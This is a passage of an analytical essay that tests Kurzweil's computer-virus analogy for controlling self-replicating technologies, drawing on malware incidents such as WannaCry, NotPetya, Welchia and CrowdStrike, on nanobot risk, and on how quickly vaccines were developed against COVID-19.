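Each ratio in the table is an estimate of yearly harm divided by an estimate of yearly benefit. The low ratios use low estimates of harm and a benefit of $30 trillion, the middle ratios use a benefit of $11 trillion, and the high ratios use high estimates of harm and a benefit of $5 trillion.

| What counts as harm | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worms only, defence left out | 0.005% | 0.02% | 0.4% |
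| All attacks on organisations' systems, defence left out | 0.2% | 1.8% | 11% |
| All cybercrime, defence included | 0.3% | 4.5% | 20% |

Nobody publishes a yearly total for damage from worms, so the first row uses only WannaCry and NotPetya, the two very costly outbreaks of 2017. Together they caused perhaps $14 billion to $20 billion of damage, or $1.4 billion to $2 billion a year when spread over the ten years from 2016 to 2025. The high ratio assumes that every year has outbreaks as costly as those of 2017. Smaller worms would add some damage, but probably not enough to change the comparison.

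For attacks on organisations, the middle ratio uses the GovAI figure of $200 billion. The low ratio uses that figure without the tripling for other incidents, and the high ratio applies KPMG's estimate for Britain, a loss of 0.5 percent of GDP, to the whole world. The last row uses the GovAI total and the ends of its confidence interval.

In the table, Kurzweil's ceiling of 0.1 percent for harm as a share of benefit holds only for worms, and only at the low and middle estimates. A looser ceiling of 1 percent holds for worms at every estimate, but for the wider counts it holds only if the harm is at the bottom of its range and the benefit at the top. His 2006 claim that the benefit is "hundreds of times greater" than the harm therefore still holds for self-replicating code, but probably not for malware in general. For all cybercrime, the benefit is more likely around 20 times the harm.

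Defence spending alone exceeds the 0.1 percent ceiling. At $100 billion a year, it is about 0.9 percent of the middle benefit figure, even if no attack ever succeeds. It would fall below 0.1 percent only if the benefit exceeded $100 trillion a year, which is nearly the whole world's output. Kurzweil seems to have counted the damage from attacks that got past the defences, but not the cost of the defences themselves.

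Even at the worst ratio in the table, the benefit is five times as large as the harm, so none of this makes giving up computers sensible. But the harm can grow even as it shrinks relative to the benefit. Anderson and colleagues found that the value of payment fraud more than doubled in seven years, while its share of payments fell slightly because people were paying for so much more online. Banks can reasonably call the smaller share progress, even though criminals took more money.

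An average is also a poor guide to rare disasters. Geer quotes a warning that when losses are heavy-tailed, extreme events determine almost the entire average. Nearly all of the worm estimate, for example, comes from two outbreaks less than seven weeks apart. In 2004 Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, who had both analysed Slammer, estimated that a worm written to destroy Windows machines could do $50 billion of direct damage in the United States. One such outbreak in the past decade would have made the average several times larger.

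### WannaCry

WannaCry, a ransomware worm that demanded $300 or more in bitcoin from each victim, began spreading on 12 May 2017. It used the Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had kept secret, and scanned for vulnerable machines on the local network and across the internet. Within a few days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Most of the computers ran Windows 7 without the available patch.

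Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped WannaCry on its first afternoon, largely by accident. He noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address before doing anything else, and he registered the address for about $11 so that he could count the infections. WannaCry shut itself down whenever the address responded. Researchers still don't know for certain why its creators included this check. One theory is that it was a clumsy attempt to detect analysts' test systems, which often respond to every web request.

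The registration prevented much harm, particularly in the United States, where the working day had just begun. It did not help machines that WannaCry had already encrypted, and variants without a working switch kept circulating. One of them stopped production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in August 2018.

The worm badly disrupted England's National Health Service, which was not its target. The National Audit Office found that the attack affected at least 80 of 236 hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The health department later estimated the cost at £92 million. A firm that models cyber risk gave an early estimate of $4 billion in losses worldwide, and Lukosiute and colleagues put the top of the range at $10 billion. The attackers collected well under $200,000 in the first weeks. The British and American governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

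### NotPetya

NotPetya was worse, and prompt patching would not have been enough to stop it. On 27 June 2017 attackers sent it out through the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used for their taxes. Once inside a network, it used the same Windows flaw as WannaCry, but it also collected passwords from infected machines' memory and used them to log in to others. It could therefore spread from one unpatched computer with an administrator's password in memory to thousands of fully patched ones. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims had no way to recover their files, so the attackers' purpose was evidently destruction.

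NotPetya arrived in a software update, although automatic updates had been one of the main security improvements of the previous decade. It could spread from a company's office in Ukraine to the rest of its worldwide network. The shipping line Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and put its loss at up to $300 million. The only surviving copy of the system that controlled its users' access was on a machine in Ghana that a power cut had happened to disconnect. Merck, the American drug company, claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers. A White House estimate put the total damage at about $10 billion.

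No response halted NotPetya the way Hutchins halted WannaCry. Researchers soon found that a file with a particular name would protect a machine, but most of the damage had already happened. The outbreak ended mainly because NotPetya's creators chose to have it search for victims inside the networks it had entered and not scan the whole internet, so it ran out of machines to reach. Western governments identified the creators as Russian military intelligence, whose target was Ukraine.

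Much of the harm fell on companies that NotPetya never infected. In *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva traced the supply chains of the infected firms and estimated that their customers lost about $7.3 billion in profits, four times what the infected firms reported. Surveys that ask businesses about attacks on their own systems largely miss such losses. Anderson and colleagues wrote that they had to decide whether outbreaks released by governments count as cybercrime. Excluding them would remove NotPetya, the most expensive worm in history, from the statistics.

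### Change Healthcare

The attack on Change Healthcare in February 2024 did comparable damage through one company. Change, part of the insurer UnitedHealth, passes bills and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. It handles about 15 billion transactions a year and has a role in roughly one in three patient records. The attackers logged in to a remote-access system with a stolen password. UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress that the system did not require a second proof of identity. Nine days later the attackers encrypted Change's systems, and UnitedHealth disconnected them to contain the attack.

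Pharmacies could not check patients' insurance, and hospitals could not bill for their work. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals the following month, 94 percent reported financial damage and 74 percent reported effects on patient care, such as delays in authorising treatment. UnitedHealth lent providers about $9 billion to keep them operating and estimated its own cost for 2024 at about $3.1 billion. The theft affected the data of some 190 million people. Paying the ransom did not secure the data, because the ransomware group kept all the money and its unpaid partner, who had carried out the attack, still had a copy.

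The hospitals could not defend themselves against this. Even if they patched every machine, they could still lose their income because a company they might never have dealt with directly had left one login poorly protected. Geer had described this kind of risk in 2018, explaining that people depend on whatever their suppliers depend on, and that markets tend to reduce the alternatives to the single most efficient one. He recommends keeping other ways of doing the job, including manual ones, that do not fail for the same reason, although they look wasteful in every year without a disaster. Such damage can also happen without an attacker, as it did five months later when the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update.

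### Physical damage

Kurzweil wrote in 2000 that computer viruses are "not usually deadly to humans". He was right about the viruses of the time, which could destroy data but had little connection to machinery. Stuxnet, discovered in June 2010, was the first worm known to have destroyed industrial equipment. It spread through Windows machines, often on USB sticks, using four flaws that had no patch. It targeted the controllers that ran the uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke, while showing the operators recordings of normal readings.

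Inspectors' reports suggest that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, neither of which has admitted it. The worm also spread beyond its target and had infected about 100,000 computers by that September. As with Slammer, it did little harm to most victims because of a decision by its creators, who made Stuxnet check for the exact arrangement of equipment at Natanz before acting.

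Later attacks reached equipment that civilians rely on. In December 2015 intruders cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. In 2017 others planted malware in the emergency shutdown system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. A fault in their code seems to have triggered a shutdown and revealed the intrusion. Nobody died in either attack. Such attacks have been rare because they require detailed knowledge of a particular plant and usually the resources of a government.

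### Deaths in hospitals

Ransomware can kill with much less effort, by cutting doctors off from the records, scanners and laboratory results they need. This is hard to prove in any single case. In September 2020, a ransomware attack on Düsseldorf's university hospital forced an ambulance to take a woman to another city, and she died. German prosecutors opened a homicide investigation but concluded that she was so ill that the delay had probably made no difference. In 2025, a London hospital trust confirmed that a long wait for a blood test, caused by an attack on its laboratory supplier the year before, was one of several factors in a patient's death.

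Statistical studies can detect harm that isn't apparent in individual cases. In their 2023 working paper *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay used insurance claims from Medicare, the public programme for older people, to compare American hospitals hit by ransomware with other hospitals over the same weeks. The number of patients at the attacked hospitals fell by about a fifth in the first week. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, the share who died there rose from about 3% to about 4%. The researchers estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

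Studying patients who were already in hospital when the attack began makes sense, because diverting healthier patients elsewhere could not have left an unusually sick group behind. But the estimate depends on a small number of extra deaths, and an attacked hospital's records may be less reliable than usual. The estimate also excludes younger patients, people with private insurance and anyone whose ambulance had to go elsewhere, so the total number of deaths is probably higher.

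Dameff and colleagues (2023) studied two emergency departments near a San Diego hospital group that ransomware disabled for about four weeks in 2021. The two departments were not attacked, but they received 35 percent more ambulances. The number of patients who left without seeing a doctor more than doubled, and confirmed strokes rose from 22 in the four weeks before the attack to 47 during it. The study did not measure deaths. A follow-up found that survival in good condition after a cardiac arrest outside hospital fell from 40 percent to under 5 percent, but the sample was so small that chance could explain part of the drop.

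Ghafur and colleagues (2019) found that admissions at the English hospitals infected by WannaCry fell by about 6 percent during the attack week, with no increase in deaths. WannaCry disrupted most of them for days, while a targeted ransomware attack can disable a hospital for weeks.

These deaths barely affect the ratio. If each of the 42 to 67 counts as a loss of $10 million, close to the value American regulators put on a life, they add $70 million to $110 million a year. That is about 0.001 percent of the middle estimate of the benefit, too little for a reader to tell from the ratio alone that malware had started to kill people.

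### "At a nuisance level"

For most users, Kurzweil's 2003 description of viruses was still fair in 2006. The research firm Computer Economics estimated that malware did $13.3 billion of damage worldwide that year, down from $17.5 billion in 2004. If the digital economy was then about 5 percent of world output, the damage equalled about 0.5 percent of the digital economy. The firm's methods were loose and it left out the cost of defence, but its figure agrees with Kurzweil's estimate for that year. Worms had disrupted banks and an emergency call centre, but no study had linked any of them to a measurable number of deaths.

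The description is wrong today for malware as a whole. Attacks have cost individual companies more than $1 billion, delayed payments across a national health system, and probably killed dozens of hospital patients. The description still fits self-replicating code alone in most years. However, 2017 was a serious exception, and since 2025 new worms have been spreading through the online libraries where programmers download code.

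Joy thought that replicating software could at worst disable a machine or a network. It can now do more harm, partly because malware has improved but also because more depends on computers. WannaCry used much the same method as the worms of 2003, but by 2017 hospitals kept their records and ran their scanners on the machines it disabled.

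## Does the argument hold for replicators that can kill, such as nanobots?

Malware has so far caused deaths only indirectly, and so few that finding most of them takes careful statistics. Joy was worried about replicators that could kill millions of people directly, and Kurzweil thought the computer virus precedent applied even more strongly to those. He conceded in 2000 that computer viruses lack the lethal potential of germs and destructive nanotechnology, but wrote that this "strengthens my observation". He reasoned that people release so many computer viruses partly because the viruses rarely kill anyone, and that the response is "relatively relaxed" for the same reason. By this reasoning, fewer people would create a replicator that could kill on a large scale, and the defence against it would be far stronger.

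Ransomware allows a small test of this. When German police told the attackers in the Düsseldorf case that they had hit a hospital, the attackers handed over the key to its files. Several ransomware groups promised in 2020 to leave hospitals alone. But two months before the Change Healthcare attack, the group behind it dropped its rule against hitting hospitals, after an FBI operation against the group. Danger to life therefore restrained some criminals some of the time. Hospitals' defences didn't become vastly stronger, though Kurzweil could fairly answer that by a large scale he meant more than a few dozen deaths.

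### Fewer attempts, more damage

The expected harm from a replicator in a year is the number of attempts to release one, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage per success. Kurzweil's two effects reduce the number of attempts and the chance of success, but Joy feared the damage a success would do.

Lethal replicators could do more harm than computer viruses even if far fewer succeed, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose people release 10,000 computer viruses a year, 1 percent of them succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage. That is 100 successes and $1 billion of harm a year. Now suppose lethality has the effects Kurzweil expected, so that only ten people a year try to release a lethal replicator and stronger defences let through only 0.1 percent of attempts. Successes fall from 100 a year to an average of one a century. But if each success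 kills 100 million people, the expected toll is a million deaths a year.

At $10 million per life, a million deaths a year is a loss of $10 trillion, 10,000 times the harm from the computer viruses. The annual loss would fall to $1 billion only if an attempt succeeded just once in a million years. With ten attempts a year, the defence could let through only one in ten million.

The result depends heavily on the damage figure. If a lethal replicator could kill at most 1,000 people, the same rates would give ten expected deaths a year, worth $100 million, and Kurzweil would be right that the lethal case is less harmful. The two cases are equally harmful at 10,000 deaths per success. His reasoning therefore works for a replicator that dies out early but not for one that keeps spreading, which is the case he needed it to cover.

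Rare disasters also give defenders little practice. Software companies learned from worms because the attacks kept coming, but defenders who see one failure a century can't learn that way. A quiet period would also prove little. If there are ten attempts a year for ten years, a defence that lets through 0.1 percent of attempts has a 90 percent chance of stopping them all, and one that lets through 1 percent still has a 37 percent chance.

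The British astronomer Martin Rees, in *Science in a Complex World*, made a related point about the Cold War, that surviving a risk doesn't show it was sensible to take. Someone who plays Russian roulette for £100 is foolish, even though they will probably end up alive and £100 richer.

### Losses that nobody can repair

Kurzweil's damage-to-benefit ratio is a reasonable measure when people can recover from the damage. A company that loses a week's work to a worm resumes work the next week, and over the years the benefits of computers outweigh many such losses.

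The ratio of damage to benefit is misleading when a loss is permanent. Suppose two technologies bring the same benefit every year. The first loses 0.1 percent of its benefit each year to damage that people repair, so after 1,000 years it still delivers 99.9 percent of its benefit each year. The second has a 0.1 percent chance each year of killing everyone and otherwise does no damage. If we count only the benefit lost in the year everyone dies, its average annual loss is also 0.1 percent, yet the chance that anyone is still alive after 1,000 years is only about 37 percent. The ratio is the same for both technologies because it leaves out the benefit lost in all later years.

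Compensation fails for a similar reason, since no developer could pay for the destruction of the biosphere. Joy cited an argument by David Forrest about strict liability, a rule that makes developers pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were. In theory, a firm under that rule should never develop nanotechnology. Joy took this to mean that only government regulation was left, which he did not find comforting.

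Holding back also does permanent harm. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (Extropy Institute, 2000), a reply to Joy, the philosopher Max More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's Wager, in which an infinite stake decides the matter whatever the odds. More thought worldwide relinquishment had practically no chance of succeeding. Like Kurzweil, he expected partial relinquishment to favour irresponsible developers, while patients died for lack of treatments.

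This is a strong objection to Joy's remedy, but it doesn't make the ratio a good measure of the danger. More himself expected less careful developers to ignore even fine-grained safeguards, which is a reason to think attempts will happen.

### Rees and the virus writers

Kurzweil's precedent is about how well people contained computer viruses, but Rees drew a different lesson from the fact that anyone wrote them. In his lecture *Dark Material*, Rees (2006) warned that technology would soon let a single person cause massive disruption. A fanatic, or someone with "the mindset of those who now design computer viruses", could do it without an organised network. He compared that mindset to an arsonist's. Physics Today's *Is humanity on the eve of destruction* (2006) also quotes him saying that "just one could be too many".

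On this reading, viruses are evidence about the first factor in the formula. Thousands of people with some technical skill released self-replicating programs, often without a financial or ideological motive. *Molecular Manufacturing*, an essay on preparing for advanced nanotechnology, lists "irresponsible hobbyists" among those who might release grey goo.

The obvious weakness in Rees's comparison is that virus writers are a poor sample of people willing to kill. Many were ordinary teenagers who later lost interest, and many probably would not have written viruses if they had expected deaths. Most of the worms of 2001 to 2004 could have destroyed their victims' data but didn't. Kurzweil makes this point about deterrence, and it seems right but incomplete.

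But deterrence works best on people with a specific goal. Gulf Times' *Biomedical advances pose new threats* makes this point about engineered germs. Nobody can predict or control how a germ will spread, which discourages governments and terrorist groups with specific aims but might not discourage an unbalanced loner who thinks there are too many people on the planet. The worked example already assumes that lethality deters 999 of every 1,000 potential authors, and Rees worries about the ten who remain.

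Deterrence also does not prevent accidents, and Joy and Kurzweil disagreed about how likely those are. Kurzweil (2006) thought it very hard to build something deadly on a massive scale by accident, because it takes "exquisite engineering directed at a destructive goal". Joy told Casey Walker in *An Interview with Bill Joy* that he worried less about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture with a disastrous outcome that nobody foresaw.

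The history of software partly supports both views. I know of no harmless program that accidentally became a worm, which supports Kurzweil. But once someone has deliberately built a replicator, small mistakes can matter a great deal, as they did with the Morris worm.

Rees did not conclude that Joy was right, and in the 2006 lecture he called it naive to put the brakes on the underlying science. He also called the belief that whatever is possible will be done somewhere "exceedingly dangerous", whether or not it is true, because it makes people give up. He later came close to that belief himself. In the University of Bath's *The World in 2050 and Beyond* (2017), he wrote that "Whatever can be done will be done by someone, somewhere", and doubted that anyone could enforce rules on biotechnology worldwide, any more than drug or tax laws.

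### Does the defence have to be perfect?

Joy told Walker that nuclear attackers have an advantage over defenders because "defense has to be perfect". He applied the same argument to engineered viruses. A defender would have to stop all of them, including kinds nobody had seen before, and Joy thought that was impossible.

A nuclear warhead that gets through destroys a city at once, but a replicator starts small. A defence can miss many replicators and still prevent a catastrophe if it keeps their spread below the epidemic threshold. For example, if each case leads to 0.8 new ones on average, a single release causes an average of 1/(1 − 0.8), or five, cases in total before dying out.

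Joy's point about unknown replicators is harder to answer. An unrecognised replicator spreads freely at first, so the outcome depends on whether defenders find it early enough. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (2000), examines physical limits on how fast nanobots could spread. ("Ecophagy" means eating the environment.) One limit is the heat they would release, which Freitas assumes to be about 100 megajoules for every kilogram of material converted. The paper estimates that nanobots slow enough to add only about 4°C to global warming would need some 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster ones would run hotter and be easier to detect.

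The dry matter of all living things weighs about 10¹⁵ kilograms, so by a rough calculation, replicators converting all of it would release about 10²³ joules of heat. Over 20 months, that is about 100 times the rate at which humanity uses energy. Over one week, it is about as much heat as the Earth receives from the sun in that time. Joy had quoted Drexler's warning that replicators could reduce the biosphere to dust "in a matter of days", but on Freitas's assumptions, the heat released at that speed would be impossible to miss.

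A population of nanobots that doubles steadily gives off most of its heat in the last few doublings, so defenders would have to detect it from local traces long before the world's average temperature changed. They would also need a way to destroy it.

### Are nanobots possible?

Nobody has built a self-replicating nanobot, and it is unclear whether anyone could. In 2000 Joy thought a breakthrough was quite likely within 20 years for assemblers, molecular machines that build things molecule by molecule. Kurzweil thought self-replicating nanomachines were "probably more than two decades" away.

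The chemist Richard Smalley argued in a 2003 exchange with Drexler that mechanical fingers would be too fat and too sticky to put individual atoms in place. Drexler replied that his designs did not need such fingers. A 2004 report by Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating nanomachines were possible. The US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict what molecular manufacturing might achieve.

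Researchers have since built simple moving devices out of DNA. In 2021 an American team reported that clusters of frog cells could push loose cells together into new clusters, but only in a dish where the researchers supplied the loose cells. Neither is close to a machine that feeds itself in the wild. But living cells already replicate at a very small scale, so it would be rash to rule out an artificial version for ever.

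Drexler came to think that grey goo was a distraction. He and Chris Phoenix wrote in 2004 that molecular manufacturing did not need free-living replicators, and that someone would have to build one deliberately. Kurzweil accepted that factories did not need obvious self-replication, but thought that self-replication would remain hidden within the system and that grey goo was still possible.

### What software defenders had that others would lack

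If someone did build such a nanobot, defenders would lack some of the best tools they have against malware. The most effective measures against worms changed the machines under attack. Microsoft, for example, could turn on a firewall on millions of PCs with one update. Defenders have no comparable way to change a forest or the bacteria in the soil.

Nanotechnologists could build Merkle's broadcast architecture, the counterpart of code signing, into their own devices. But Kurzweil admitted in 2006 that a determined person could defeat it. It also would not restrain anyone who built a nanobot without it.

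Defenders also could not restore what they lost. After NotPetya, Maersk reinstalled its software from copies that existed elsewhere and was working again within weeks. People who are killed cannot be restored this way, and a destroyed ecosystem may take centuries to recover, if it ever does.

Speed is more favourable to the defence. Slammer spread so fast because it needed only a network connection. A nanobot would have to collect material and energy for each copy and then travel through air, water or soil, while a description of it could reach every laboratory within seconds. But antivirus companies send signatures to scanners that customers have already installed, and no comparable equipment exists for nanobots. Building enough of it after an outbreak began might take too long. This counts against Kurzweil's view in 2003 that it was too early to build specific defences, although a society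 can hardly build a detector for a machine that nobody knows how to make.

### Welchia and other defensive worms

The policing nanobots that Kurzweil calls "blue goo" have a close equivalent in software. Programmers have been writing replicators to remove other replicators since the early 1970s, when a program called Reaper moved around the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, deleting an experimental program called Creeper.

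The best-known attempt came in August 2003, when someone released Welchia, also called Nachi, a week after the Blaster worm appeared. Welchia got into Windows machines through the same flaw as Blaster. Bekker (2003), in *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster*, described it as apparently "a misguided attempt to do good". It deleted Blaster if it found it, then tried to download and install Microsoft's patch. Its author programmed it to delete itself at the start of 2004.

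Welchia did a lot of harm anyway. Before attacking an address, it sent a short message called a ping to check whether a machine was there, and pings from thousands of copies swamped the networks the worm was supposed to protect. A presentation to the network operators' group NANOG explained that Welchia concentrated on addresses close to its own, so the traffic hit some networks much harder than others. Rowe (2003) reported in *Urgent* that the pings "effectively stopped all traffic" at Oakland University in Michigan, which was also dealing with the effects of a power cut. Naraine (2003) reported in *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* that the worm temporarily disabled the system the US State Department used to screen visa applicants.

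A Symantec manager quoted in InternetNews' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* said that Welchia was even preventing administrators from removing Blaster. In *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, Nicholas Weaver (2003) cited a news report that Welchia had made three-quarters of the US Navy and Marine Corps network unusable. He thought this should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

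Welchia was also late. It arrived seven days after Blaster's release, and Blaster's activity had begun to fall within about eight hours. Even an hour's delay would have mattered, because Blaster doubled about every nine minutes at first. A defensive worm that spread at the same rate but started an hour later would have had only about one copy for every hundred of Blaster's until the worms started running out of machines to infect. To catch up, it would have had to spread faster than Blaster, which would have created even more traffic.

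Better designs may be possible despite one anonymous programmer's failure. After Code Red, a programmer published a defensive worm called CRclean that sent itself only to infected machines that attacked it. This would have added much less traffic, but nobody seems to have released it. Hajime, which appeared in 2016, spread through the same kinds of cameras and routers as Mirai and closed some of the openings Mirai used. It did little visible harm, but its protection disappeared when the owner restarted the device, and its unknown author could have sent new commands to hundreds of thousands of machines at any time.

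### Do the defenders have to replicate?

Kurzweil and Freitas disagreed about whether blue goo would need to copy itself. As Kurzweil described the debate, Freitas proposed a system that would detect a harmful nanobot, quickly design something to destroy it, and mass-produce the antidote in factories. Kurzweil thought this would work at first, but he expected that a fixed defence that could not replicate would eventually fail as nanobots became more intelligent. He pointed out that the immune system, which evolved, does replicate.

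The history of software security mostly supports Freitas. A few companies produce antivirus signatures and patches, make as many copies as they need, and can stop at any time. Nearly all the successful defences worked this way, and defensive worms never became part of normal practice. Kurzweil's test case is therefore evidence against the self-replicating defences he thought nanotechnology would eventually need.

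Still, copying a patch takes almost no resources, whereas a factory needs raw materials for every physical defender it makes. Suppose the world's factories can make a trillion defenders a day, each able to destroy one nanobot, and that the nanobots double every day. Starting from a single one, the nanobots pass a trillion after 40 days. If the factories start before then, they can make defenders faster than the nanobots multiply. If they start much later, they fall further behind every day. Freitas's plan thus depends on early detection, or on a large stockpile of defenders that would work against a nanobot nobody had seen before. Kurzweil's replicating defenders could catch up from further behind, but like Welchia, they would be hard to stop.

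### When the defence does the damage

Drexler proposed an active shield against dangerous replicators, a sort of immune system for the biosphere. Joy objected that nothing could stop such a shield from "developing autoimmune problems" and attacking the biosphere itself.

Software defences have failed in this way. In 2010 an update from the antivirus company McAfee misidentified an essential Windows file as a virus and disabled large numbers of office PCs. A much larger failure came on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file of detection rules. Its program on each machine expected 20 input values, but one of the new rules referred to a 21st. The program then tried to read memory outside its allotted area, and because it ran in the core of Windows, the whole machine crashed.

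CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed by then, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, so technicians had to delete the file from them one by one. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, which is comparable to the damage from WannaCry, although no attacker was involved.

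Kurzweil replied to Joy's objection in 2006 that autoimmune diseases are real, but "that is not a reason to not have an immune system", since we would not live long without one. Most of CrowdStrike's customers apparently judged its software the same way, since they kept using it.

An autoimmune disease, however, harms only one person, because everyone has a separate immune system. A single shield for the whole biosphere would be more like CrowdStrike's software, which failed in the same way on millions of machines within minutes. That damage ended because CrowdStrike could withdraw the file and technicians could repair the machines. Nobody could withdraw a self-replicating shield that its makers no longer controlled, or undo the harm it had done to living things. An enemy could also take over the shield, as NotPetya's creators took over a software update system.

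The usual protection against such mistakes is to release an update to a few machines first and wait. CrowdStrike did this with new versions of its program but sent detection rules to everyone at once, because the rules were meant to stop new attacks quickly. It now releases the rules in stages too, so some customers get them later. There would be no time for stages against something as fast as Slammer. Freitas's slowest nanobots would take 20 months, which leaves time for testing if someone detects them early.

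## Does the precedent carry over to engineered pathogens?

Kurzweil thought engineered germs were a more immediate danger than nanobots, and he used the software immune system as his model for stopping them. Part of the comparison has held up well, because scientists can now design a vaccine about as fast as an antivirus company can write a signature. But testing the vaccine, making billions of doses and persuading people to take them still takes months or years. And some discoveries about pathogens are dangerous to publish even after a long delay, because nobody is developing a countermeasure.

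### Kurzweil's rapid-response system

The comparison starts from the idea that genes are code, or "little software programs", as Kurzweil (2006) called them. If that is right, defenders can read a new virus's code and write something to block it. In *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology*, a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations in November 2005, Kurzweil said he had urged Congress and the US Army to set up a "rapid-response system" based on this idea. It would use new kinds of vaccine, as well as RNA interference, a technique that switches off chosen genes with short pieces of genetic material. He also wanted random blood tests around the world to pick up unknown pathogens early. He thought it would be a good result to do "half as well" against biological viruses as against software viruses.

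As evidence of progress, he told the audience that scientists had needed 15 years to sequence HIV but only 31 days to sequence the SARS virus. The HIV figure is wrong. Researchers published the full sequence of HIV in early 1985, less than two years after first isolating it. Sequencing did become much faster, but not by as much as he suggested.

Regulation was Kurzweil's main worry. In a letter of advice to the President, published by the online magazine Edge, he credited the success against software viruses to the absence of "sluggish regulatory procedures" and asked for the same speed in biology. In his 2003 testimony, he asked the public to tolerate more risk from new treatments. He also warned that there would be no time to develop a specific countermeasure for each new threat, so he wanted drugs that work against many viruses at once. That request is sensible, but it departs from his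 own model, because such drugs are more like a firewall than like antivirus software, where companies mostly wrote a specific countermeasure for each virus.

American regulators had already moved in the direction he wanted. Since 2002 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve some treatments for deadly agents based on animal tests of effectiveness and human tests of safety. In 2004 Congress let the FDA authorise unapproved products in an emergency. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, later paid for something close to his rapid-response system. DARPA (2017) described a programme that would give people genetic instructions for making antibodies, protect them for weeks or months, and halt an outbreak by "creating a firewall".

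One company in the DARPA programme, AbCellera, found an antibody against COVID-19 in the blood of an early survivor. About three months later, its partner Eli Lilly began testing it in patients, injecting the antibody itself rather than instructions for making it. The FDA authorised it in November 2020 but withdrew the authorisation for using it alone in April 2021 because new variants resisted it, much as a computer virus can evade an antivirus signature by changing its code.

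### The response step by step

The table compares typical responses to malware with the development of the first COVID-19 vaccines. The testing and trial-batch figures are for Moderna's vaccine.

| Step | Malware | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Minutes to days | About a month from the first known cases to the public report of 31 December 2019 |
| Analysis | Hours to a day or so | Genetic sequence complete by 5 January 2020, public on 11 January |
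| Design | Minutes to hours for a signature, days to weeks for a patch | Two days |
| Testing | Hours for a signature, days to weeks for a patch | Nine months |
| Manufacture | Almost free copying | 25 days for the first trial batch, the whole of 2021 for roughly ten billion doses |
| Delivery | Minutes to weeks with automatic updates | About a year to reach half the world's population |

Analysis and design are the steps that behave like software. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, a team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory received the virus's genome and within three hours had candidate signatures for detecting it. "Signature" means much the same here as in the antivirus industry, a stretch of code that identifies one pathogen and no other. The laboratory also faces the same difficulty as that industry, because some viruses mutate so fast that few stretches stay the same.

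According to Science Friday's *How AI Supercharges Drug Research*, Moderna had the sequence for its vaccine two days after the coronavirus's genome became public, and its first clinical batch on 7 February. Science Friday gives much of the credit to machine learning. IEEE Spectrum's *What AI Can–and Can’t–Do in the Race for a Coronavirus Vaccine* describes a more limited role for such tools, helping researchers predict which parts of the virus would provoke an immune response. Moderna and its government partners could also draw on years of research on related coronaviruses, so they already knew which protein to target.

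The FDA authorised Moderna's vaccine on 18 December 2020, 342 days after the genome's release. Design took two of those days, so faster design could have saved little time. The first volunteer received a dose on day 65, and human trials and the FDA's review took the remaining 277 days, 81 percent of the total.

Britain had authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine slightly earlier, after 326 days. The current target is to have a vaccine ready for emergency authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccine development, proposed this target in 2021, and the G7 governments endorsed it. CEPI plans to save most of the time by testing prototype vaccines against each important family of viruses in advance and keeping trial sites and factories ready. Having doses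 of an experimental vaccine ready allowed Uganda to begin a trial against Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, four days after declaring an outbreak in 2025.

Developing a vaccine in 100 days would be fast, but an epidemic can spread widely in that time. In many places, COVID-19 cases doubled about every three days before people began to keep apart. At that rate, one case would become more than eight billion after 33 doublings, or 99 days. Real epidemics slow well before then as people recover and change their behaviour, but a vaccine can't do much good on day 100 unless something else slows the spread first. If masks, testing and distancing lengthened the doubling time to ten days, an outbreak of 1,000 cases would grow to about a million in 100 days, and the vaccine could still protect nearly everyone.

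Relative to how fast the worm and the virus could spread, the first COVID-19 vaccine was a quicker response than the blocking of Slammer. Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, so the hour before most sites blocked it was long enough for more than 420 doublings. The 326 days before the first authorised vaccine were long enough for about 109 doublings of the coronavirus. People also had time to slow the coronavirus before the vaccine arrived, but nobody could slow Slammer before it had reached nearly all its victims.

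### Why testing is slow

IBM's automated laboratory tested a computer virus by letting it infect decoy programs. The medical equivalent would be to infect volunteers deliberately, which few doctors would do with a deadly disease that has no cure. Moderna instead gave about 30,000 people either the vaccine or a placebo and waited for some of them to catch COVID-19. The trial began in late July, and by mid-November there had been 95 cases, 90 of them in the placebo group. The FDA's review then took 18 days, about 5 percent of the 342 days, while the trials accounted for most of the delay.

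Kurzweil could reply that regulators required those trials. In 2020, some researchers did propose deliberately infecting young, healthy volunteers, which might have saved weeks or months. But vaccines are given to healthy people and can't be removed afterwards, so the trials protect against a kind of harm that software companies rarely have to consider. When CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed 8.5 million computers, technicians got them working again by deleting the file.

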